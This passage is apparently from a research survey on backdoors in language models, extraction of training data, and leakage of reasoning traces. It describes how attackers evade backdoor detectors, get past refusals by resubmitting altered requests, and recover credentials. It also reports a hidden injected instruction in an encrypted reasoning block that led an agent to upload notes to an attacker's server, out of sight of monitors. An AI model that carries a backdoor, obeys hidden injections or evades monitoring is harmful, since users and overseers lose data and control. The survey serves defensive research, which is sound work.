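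Even a very good probe could raise too many false alarms to be practical in an agent. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 steps and the probe wrongly flags 1% of normal steps, the operator would get about 1,000 false alarms for each appearance of the trigger.

Activations that reveal the trigger don't necessarily cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but such features did not always control the switch. Removing certain features from the running state that passes between layers did suppress it.

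Haselhorst and colleagues use activations to look for a backdoor before it is triggered. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns only the suspect model's normal computation, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. They then rank 518 groups of test prompts by this difference. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, which would give a human investigator a strong hint.

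They had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real search. The method is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. In that respect it complements Microsoft's scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a more ambitious attempt to use a model's internals to reconstruct triggers that are based on meaning. It succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

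### Comparing and inspecting weights

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so a defender can subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

The difference $\Delta W$ contains every change that fine-tuning made, harmless or not. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) find the directions in which $\Delta W$ acts most strongly and translate each into a ranked list of words. On backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, their best method ranked a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. They knew which word to look for, but a real investigator would have to spot it in the lists.

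They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One variant of the trigger-search method ranked the trigger as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to a word, but the defender still has to check whether that word causes harmful behavior.

Attackers can evade these comparisons. If they penalise the model during fine-tuning for departing from the base model on clean text, comparing outputs or activations can fail, though comparing weights still works. Reordering the units inside a layer defeats the weight comparison instead, because the subtraction then pairs up unrelated numbers, even though the model computes exactly what it did before. No method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both tricks.

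Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, never runs the suspect model at all. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, Khilar measures how strongly $\Delta W$ acts on that token in the early layers. This raw score $s_v$ is nearly useless by itself, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes

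$$z_v=\frac{s_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across a handful of clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with under half a billion parameters.

An attacker who knows the method can train the model to keep this score low. When Khilar tried that, recovery fell to zero, but the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy stayed the same. Other detectors use the weights only to classify a model as clean or poisoned, and they may not scale well. Khilar cites one whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 (0.5 is chance) on a 7-billion-parameter one.

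### Removing a backdoor

A defender can find a trace of the trigger in the weights and still not know what to remove. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

Further training is the more common remedy, but training on clean data did not remove the backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues or those planted by Boisvert and colleagues. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter agent with backdoors that made it delete files, change a password or transfer money.

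Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original ones. In 40 runs, the researchers then unlearned the second backdoor, and in 35 of those runs the original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. When a model contained two to four, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them.

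The study also separated noticing the trigger from acting on it. Huang and colleagues had trained each backdoored agent to write a set phrase when it noticed the trigger, and the malicious action always came with that recognition. The attack success rate is then a product:

$$P(\text{action}\mid\text{trigger})=P(\text{recognition}\mid\text{trigger})\times P(\text{action}\mid\text{recognition, trigger})$$

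Either factor can reduce an attack's success rate to zero. In some experiments, the agent still recognised the original trigger but responded with the second backdoor's action, so the original attack's success rate was close to zero even though its trigger still made the agent misbehave.

In other runs, the researchers trained the agent to announce the known trigger and then decline the attack. The attack almost disappeared, while recognition of the trigger stayed at 100%. Because that training rewards recognition, the result shows only that an agent can recognise a trigger without carrying out the attack. Better evidence comes from the internals of one repaired model, which behaved normally when it encountered the original, supposedly unknown trigger, although its intermediate layers still favoured words related to that trigger.

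A drop in attack success rate is weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed. Training may have broken only the link between the trigger and the action, and later training could conceivably restore it. The test may also cover too few triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor, so a repair that suppresses the exact trigger might leave variants working. Tests can also miss a backdoor by chance. One that still fires 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of never firing in 300 tests.

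A more basic problem is that a defender who doesn't know the trigger may measure an attack success rate of zero before doing any repair. Huang and colleagues could measure attack success because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any efficient detector. They imagine a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

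$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \text{a negligible amount}$$

so that $D$ flags backdoored models hardly more or less often than honest ones. In the black-box version, $D$ can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. In the white-box version, $D$ also gets all the weights.

The black-box result holds for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The dishonest company adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the routine determines the output. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, so a tester has essentially no chance of finding one. Someone who inspects the weights may notice the routine but still can't find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rewrite a network so that further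 gradient descent, the usual training procedure, leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning would then not remove the backdoor, although a client would probably notice that the model had stopped learning.

The white-box result is much narrower. Its main version covers networks with one hidden layer of random features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

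An honest trainer draws each list of numbers $g_i$ from a normal distribution, leaves it fixed and trains only the $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the classifier's answer. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography, are hard to solve. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of another common type of unit, under a different hardness assumption.

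Mainstream language models don't work this way. They have many layers, and training changes their weights, whereas the proof needs random features that training leaves unchanged. The white-box theorem therefore doesn't show that backdoors in today's language models can be hidden from someone who has the weights. The black-box argument applies to these models more easily in principle. If a provider is willing to build in a backdoor, a company that only has API access can't rule it out by testing.

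Later constructions come closer to real models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor for networks with many layers that a detector couldn't find even with unlimited computing power. However, the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix, and the backdoor only makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers and guarantees that a detector can't tell the backdoored model from a slightly noisy copy of the original.

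*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but only if honest training already ends with obfuscation, a cryptographic step that hides how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions "far from practical". *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) gives a weaker result for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It describes backdoors that a defender can't trigger even with full access to the weights, so testing won't reveal them, though the weights may still look suspicious.

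These constructions need an attacker who controls the training procedure or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the same protection. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches a model to tell triggered inputs from normal ones, a defender with $m$ such examples can learn the rule efficiently by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted the theory. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

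Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which real defenders seldom have. The obstacle to defending against poisoned data is therefore getting those examples, and Microsoft's scanner is one attempt to do so. The proof offers no such reassurance for a model from an untrusted uploader, who can write anything into the weights.

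## Recovering training data from a model

The best-known early model inversion attack targeted a classifier. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart attacked a face-recognition model that took a photo and returned a confidence score for each person it could recognise. Starting from a name, they adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to raise that person's score:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x} f_y(x)$$

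Here $f_y(x)$ is the model's confidence that image $x$ shows person $y$. The result was a blurry but recognisable face. It resembled a real person because each category was a single person. For a category such as "dog", the same procedure would produce a typical dog and reveal little about any one training photo.

A classifier outputs only scores, so an attacker has to work backwards from them to the training data. A language model is trained on text and produces text, so it can repeat a memorised passage directly. But a good model also writes plausible phone numbers and passwords that never existed, and the attacker has to tell these from the real ones.

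### What each kind of attack proves

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What success proves |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data | That the record, or something very close to it, was there |
| Attribute inference | A missing fact about a known person | Possibly nothing about the training data, if the model could have guessed the fact |
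| Verbatim recovery | The text itself | That the text was in the data and the model memorised it, provided it is long and hard to predict |
| Approximate reconstruction | Text that resembles the training data in content or effect | What the dataset was like, but seldom anything about one record |

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive, for example if the set consists of one clinic's patients. The strongest attacks train many reference models, some with a given record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tried this on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

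A low average success rate can hide the people most at risk. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which membership inference barely beat chance overall but worked almost perfectly on some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

Attribute inference is easy to misread. A model that correctly gives a stranger's birthplace as London may have memorised it, or may just have guessed a big city. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, correct for such guesses. In outline, they rank each candidate answer $c$ by

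$$\log p_\theta(c\mid \text{details about the person})-\log p_\theta(c\mid \text{a generic prompt})$$

so that an answer ranks high only if it is more probable for this person than for people in general.

### Measuring memorisation

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that most measures of memorisation involve a similar subtraction, comparing a text's probability under the model with its probability under some reference. Their own reference is a second model, trained in the same way on the other half of the dataset. Anything that can be learned from both halves cancels out, leaving what is specific to the records in the first model's half.

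An older method uses canaries, made-up secrets such as random ID numbers that researchers plant in the training data. They then rank the planted string $s$ against the set $R$ of all strings in the same format, from most to least probable under the model. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) gives the resulting measure, called exposure:

$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2\text{rank}(s)$$

With 10,000 possible codes, a canary halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, and one at the top has an exposure of 13.29.

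The standard test for verbatim recovery is to give the model 50 tokens of a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, the useful quantity is the probability $p$ that a single sample contains the right continuation. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 samples contains the text is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 samples, which cost little to generate. A text that looks safe in a single test can therefore be easy to extract by repeating the query.

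At the other extreme, the model may have memorised a passage that an attacker has no practical chance of sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that if each query has a probability of $p=10^{-21}$ of producing the passage, an attacker sending a thousand queries per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it. Such a low probability can still be evidence of memorisation if the model gives comparable text outside its training data an even lower one. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could expect to recover only 12.3% of it word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

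Short matches are misleading without a comparison to text the model has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages but also about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recovery needed no memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is good evidence of memorisation.

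Counting only exact matches, by contrast, understates how much training data can be extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that 2.57% of Wikipedia sequences were extractable from OLMo 2 32B when a few small differences were allowed, compared with 1.42% for exact copies.

### Why models memorise

A model can predict most of its training text by learning general patterns. A random password follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it.

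Ustaomeroglu and colleagues demonstrated this with invented job applicants, each assigned a number computed from details in their file. Models learned the rule for computing the number when it was simple, and memorised almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models instead associated each number with the applicant's name and ID.

How much a model memorizes a secret also depends on whether the secret appears in the input during training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) fine-tuned the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B on banking queries with planted codes. When the code was visible in the input, the model could copy it, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances of each code. When the code was blanked out of the input but kept in the answer, exposure reached its maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances.

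Repetition, model size and the amount of other text all affect how much a model memorises in pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into pretraining data up to 256 times each. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The larger models memorised texts after fewer copies, and those trained on the larger corpus memorised less at any given number of copies. These two effects may have cancelled each other out in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments.

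Extraction also depended on when a text appeared in pretraining. Models did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter, and texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout.

Developers often remove duplicate documents to reduce memorisation. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports that a ninth exact copy of a passage was still detectable when eight were already in the data, so memorisation had not levelled off and removing each copy should help. However, removing duplicates can leave the same facts in the data in different words. When Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies, the model still revealed personal details. With many repetitions, an attacker who knew only the person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases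 than against the one trained on copies.

### From fragments to whole books

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues carried out the first well-known recovery of training text from a large language model. They generated many samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used the model's probabilities to pick out those most likely to be memorised. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, some of them rare or sensitive.

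Chatbots can also reveal training data, though they had seemed safer because they answer a prompt instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever sometimes made it stop repeating and produce training text. The longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, studied why this happens. They gave 500 prompts of this sort to Llama 2 70B, which stopped repeating the word in 78% of cases, though what it wrote next was often nonsense. Its uncertainty about the next token showed a sustained rise before it produced memorised text, so their "confusion-inducing" attack searches for short inputs that make the model as uncertain as possible.

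With these inputs, up to 22.2% of responses from Llama 2 70B contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found in public pretraining data. The attack also worked on Llama 3 70B Instruct, a model trained to behave as an assistant, after fine-tuning on mismatched questions and answers had weakened that training. The rate for that model was 18.8%, compared with 2.8% for an earlier fine-tuning attack. The attacker needs the model's weights to optimise the inputs and can't choose which text comes out.

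Tests of whether a chosen text can be extracted usually use books, because copyright lawsuits depend on whether models contain copies of them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

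Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given the first few words of the *Harry Potter* novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Commercial models have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked the model to continue, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers submitted randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. To avoid counting chance resemblances, they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

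| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Altered requests needed | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 0 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 0 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The table does not rank the models, because the settings differed and each row is a single run. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to go beyond the first chapter, so it is weak evidence of how much of the book is in the model's weights.

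*Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to recover. Across the eleven in-copyright books published before 2020, most experiments recovered 10% or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

A model that refuses to recite a book may still have memorised it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other production models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels enabled them to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic text had far less effect. The models must therefore have memorised the books during pretraining.

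### Recovering fine-tuning and alignment data

A developer's most valuable data is often the relatively small set of examples used to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered such examples by giving a model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, the same method Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses. This formatting first appears in post-training, so prompting a model with it tends to produce post-training data. The attack doesn't directly apply to closed models, because their customers normally can't control the formatting.

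Exact or nearly exact string matching found almost none of OLMo 2 13B's fine-tuning data in its outputs. Barbero and colleagues instead compared meanings with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. They estimate from this that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the training data the model reveals. One output, which repeated a training exercise's question and answer but gave different wrong options, scored 0.99 for similarity of meaning and 0.70 for similarity of spelling.

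They set the cut-off for a match by hand, though, and two maths exercises can be very similar without either being a copy. The tenfold figure measures how much useful content leaked and is weaker evidence that the model memorised particular records.

The extracted examples were useful as training data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 930,000 of them scored slightly higher on a school maths test than a model trained on the original data (78% against 74%), but lower on a test of following instructions (50% against 66%).

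A model trained with reinforcement learning also repeated some of its training questions word for word, although the training rewarded only good answers. For some questions, the probability of the model generating them rose from $10^{-11}$ before reinforcement learning to $10^{-5}$ after it, and Barbero and colleagues don't know why.

An attacker with the weights can learn about the fine-tuning data without generating any of it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start from the difference between the fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$ and the public base weights $\theta_0$. They search a large collection of public text for a set $B$ of examples that would push the base model in the same direction, which in simplified form means maximising

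$$\sum_{x\in B} g(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

where $g(x)$ is the change to the weights that training on $x$ would favour. On a news-classification task, a model trained on the selected texts was 80% accurate, compared with 66% for randomly selected texts and 88% for the real data.

The selected texts worked much like the real data for training but did not resemble it closely. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the selection closed most of the performance gap, but its measured distance from the true dataset was 1.329, compared with 1.331 for a random selection. A competitor could benefit from this attack, but someone looking for personal information would learn almost nothing about any person in the data.

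### What this means for private records

Famous books are a poor guide to the risk for private records. They appear on the web in many copies and quotations, whereas a customer's email or a password may appear in the training data only once. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, and Ko and colleagues use the opening of Psalm 23 as their example of memorised text.

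The planted biographies in *Hubble* are a better guide. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion training tokens, an attacker who knew the rest of it could pick the missing detail from a list of candidates almost every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. If memorisation depends on relative frequency, 16 copies there correspond to 2,400 in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. This is only a rough estimate, since larger models memorise from fewer copies.

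A single copy of a test question in the 100-billion-token corpus was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared several ways of making a conversation in the pretraining data detectable by membership inference. One had some effect when the conversation appeared once or four times, but the others needed 16 appearances. On this evidence, known methods are unlikely to recover an email that appears only once in a huge pretraining corpus. The risk is much greater for a password that many programmers have copied along with the same code.

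Fine-tuning removes most of this protection. The dataset is small, training may pass over it several times, and it comes last, so no later training dilutes it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays, job applications and medical cases. Memorisation kept rising long after the models had stopped improving on new examples, and levelled off only at about ten times that amount of training. Stopping when the models performed best on new examples prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise ordinary text, and most secrets are details of this kind. When training stopped at that point, model size had no consistent effect on memorisation.

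An attacker can recover details from a training record without knowing its exact wording. Furukawa and Oprea planted synthetic email addresses, cities and birth dates in small sets of medical and legal conversations, fine-tuned models on them, and tried to recover the details of a named person. Knowing even a little about the person, such as their symptoms, made recovery substantially more likely. The attack needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

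The attacker may also be an insider. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes a company that fine-tunes a model on internal documents and then lets it be used by an employee who isn't authorized to read some of them. The permissions on the original files don't stop the model from revealing their contents.

Leaked passwords and access keys are the most obvious danger for a coding agent. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, note that researchers have found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 public code repositories. Their attack needs only a model's text output. It trains a local copy on the model's answers, searches that copy for likely keys, and filters out invented ones. They report recovering credentials in controlled tests and from three deployed systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.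 Memorised secrets are therefore a practical problem for commercial models. The controlled tests don't show how often a key from ordinary training data would leak, because they used models deliberately fine-tuned on keys.

The evidence on agent logs is indirect. Zhao and colleagues warn that these logs can end up in training data too. How much a model then memorises probably depends on how the developer prepares them. Suppose a coding agent reads a password in a configuration file and types it into a command. If the developer trains the model to predict only the agent's own output and leaves the file's contents visible in the log, the model can learn to copy the password instead of storing it, as in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. If the developer deletes the file's contents for privacy but leaves the command, the model has nothing to copy from and must memorise the password to predict it. Redacting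 only some of a secret's appearances could therefore make the model more likely to memorise it than redacting none.

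## What reasoning traces reveal

A reasoning trace is often much longer than the answer that follows it and includes things the model would leave out of the answer, so traces are an obvious place to look for training data. An attacker can extract sensitive training data this way only if the trace contains sensitive material, the attacker can read the trace, and the material comes from the model's training rather than its context. Researchers have shown that traces often contain private data and that outsiders have sometimes been able to read them, but there is little evidence that the data came from training.

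### Private data in traces

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave eight open-weight reasoning models made-up user profiles with 26 details each, such as name, age and health conditions. Each prompt described a task, such as booking a restaurant, and asked for one of the details. The model had to decide whether sharing it was appropriate, and the prompt told it to use placeholders instead of the real values in its reasoning. The models mostly did not follow that instruction, and even the best used placeholders in only about 5% of its traces. Private data from the profiles appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model.

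The researchers then read 100 of the leaking traces and labelled the cause. In 74.8% of cases, the cause was plain recollection. For example, when asked for the user's age, the model wrote it down while deciding whether to reveal it. The set-up makes this more likely because every question names the detail at issue. A coding agent fixing a test has less reason to write out a customer's age.

Longer reasoning put more private data in the trace. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces with at least one private detail rose by about 12 percentage points, while the answers became about 10 points more private. Replacing private values in the trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer improved the privacy of answers by about 3 points on average, but the models also shared 8 points less of the information they should have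 shared.

An agent can also write down something sensitive that no single document contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that prepares an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job, and says so in a report that goes to the user's manager.

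They built 1,000 synthetic tasks of this kind. In each, the sensitive conclusion follows only from combining two to five tool results, and the task doesn't require it. They ran four models with reasoning switched on and scored each trace and final answer separately:

| | Conclusion in the answer | Conclusion not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion in the trace** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **Conclusion not in the trace** | 402 | 303 |

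The conclusion appeared in 82.4% of traces and 81.4% of answers. Reading the trace as well as the answer would have revealed something extra in 11.0% of cases. Hiding the trace would have protected little, because the answer usually revealed the conclusion too. With reasoning switched off, the same four models leaked in 89.4% of their answers, which fits Green and colleagues' finding that deliberation makes answers reveal somewhat less. These rates don't predict how often a real assistant would leak, because Qiao and colleagues designed every task to contain a tempting inference.

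### Who can read a trace

Anyone who runs an open-weight model or gets hold of its logs can read its reasoning traces. An outsider who can only communicate with the agent may also be able to extract them. Green and colleagues used a simple prompt injection to make open models repeat their reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, on average, this revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the standing instructions had not. Even without an attack, 5.55% of the models' answers contained some of their reasoning.

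The main commercial providers show at most a summary of the reasoning trace, partly because a rival could use full traces to train a copy of the model. But an agent needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, and storing every customer's reasoning is expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore encrypted the reasoning and returned it to the customer's software, which sent it back with the next request. The provider then decrypted it for the model.

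Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that nothing tied a block to the conversation it came from. Each provider appeared to use a single key for all its customers, so a block from one user's session worked in another user's session, and often with a different model from the same company. Reasoning from Claude Fable 5, for instance, was an exception and worked only with Fable 5. The researchers passed the block to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards against disclosing reasoning and got it to write out the text, without having to break the encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green had already shown in May 2026 that customers could reuse blocks out of order and across sessions.

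Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the decoded text, so they checked its length against the number of reasoning tokens that providers report and bill for. On 120 programming problems, most decoded traces had close to the reported number of tokens. A matching length makes it unlikely that the cheaper model had written a summary, but it can't rule out errors or paraphrase. Better evidence comes from public test runs in which agents handled errands for an invented person. The decoded reasoning contained that person's name and street address, which the cheaper model is unlikely to have made up.

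The researchers then decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained a sensitive item, but the average session had 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one item. The 4.9% includes benchmark sessions, many of which contained invented personal data. The blocks from genuine users' sessions contained 62 different API keys (credentials that let software use an online service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses.

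These counts are approximate. Language models sorted the findings and checked only whether a string looked like a real credential, so some of the keys may no longer have worked. The sorting may also have missed some credentials. A first pass flagged 27,165 blocks, and a stricter second pass checked 6,950 of them.

Secrets often entered the hidden reasoning when a user asked the agent to clean up a session, because the model restated a password there before removing it. The user could then publish a log that looked clean but still contained the password in a block the user couldn't read.

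The flaw also let an attacker send instructions to the model. Panfilov and colleagues hid an instruction in a block near the end of a long research session. When Claude Opus 4.7 resumed the session, it uploaded its notes to the attacker's server after every change. Neither the user nor a monitor that reads the visible text can see this kind of prompt injection.

### Closing the gap

Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about the flaw before publishing, and afterwards the attack stopped working. They also proposed several fixes, the simplest of which is to include the user's identity in the data that the provider authenticates with each block, and to reject any block that a different user sends. This would have protected the people who posted their logs, though users could still move their own blocks between sessions.

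To prevent that, the provider can also link each block to its session and to the block before it. In outline, block $n+1$ would carry the tag

$$a_{n+1}=H\big(\text{user}\,\|\,\text{session}\,\|\,H(\tau_n\,\|\,r_2)\,\|\,r_1\big)$$

where $\tau_n$ is the reasoning in the previous block, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are additional values called salts, and $\|$ means joining texts together. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. A block that somebody moves into another conversation then has the wrong fingerprint, and the server rejects it. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in its original order, which takes far more effort than reusing one block.

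But customers have good reasons to move reasoning around, such as shortening long sessions, branching them or switching to cheaper models halfway through. Panfilov and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider should normally check only that the remaining blocks are in the right order, and allow some to be missing. Alternatively, the provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer a random identifier for it, but this would require more storage and make the service more complicated.

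Neither change protects blocks that are already public. To protect those, the provider has to retire the old keys, which also stops customers from resuming old sessions unless the provider offers to reissue their blocks. People who publish agent logs can avoid the problem by deleting the blocks first.

Encryption can't hide a trace completely, because the model that continues the session has to read it. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by getting the reasoning from the model that produced it. Providers usually discard old reasoning when the user sends a new message but keep it while the model is using tools, and during that time the model can copy it into text that the user sees.

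Qu and colleagues counted an extraction as near-verbatim if its length was within 10% of the real trace's and at least 90% of the tokens matched exactly. On 360 questions, they succeeded 66.4% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 41.9% with GLM-5.2 and 30.8% with Qwen3.5-Plus. Asking for the reasoning in a later message never produced a near-verbatim copy. The attack also produced long texts from five Gemini and Claude models, in one case 33,463 tokens when the provider had reported 32,948. The evidence for these models is weaker because the researchers could check the texts only against token counts and summaries.

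In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They showed the model worked examples whose visible answers included the reasoning. They measured overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Qwen3-14B, the overlap between the visible reasoning and the hidden trace was 0.48, compared with 0.13 when they just asked the model to repeat its reasoning. But the examples changed the hidden reasoning, whose overlap with the model's normal reasoning was 0.26, compared with 0.38 for the plain request. The exposed text was still useful for training another model. When Qu and colleagues tried this method, however, the exposed text met their near-verbatim standard on fewer than 2% of questions.

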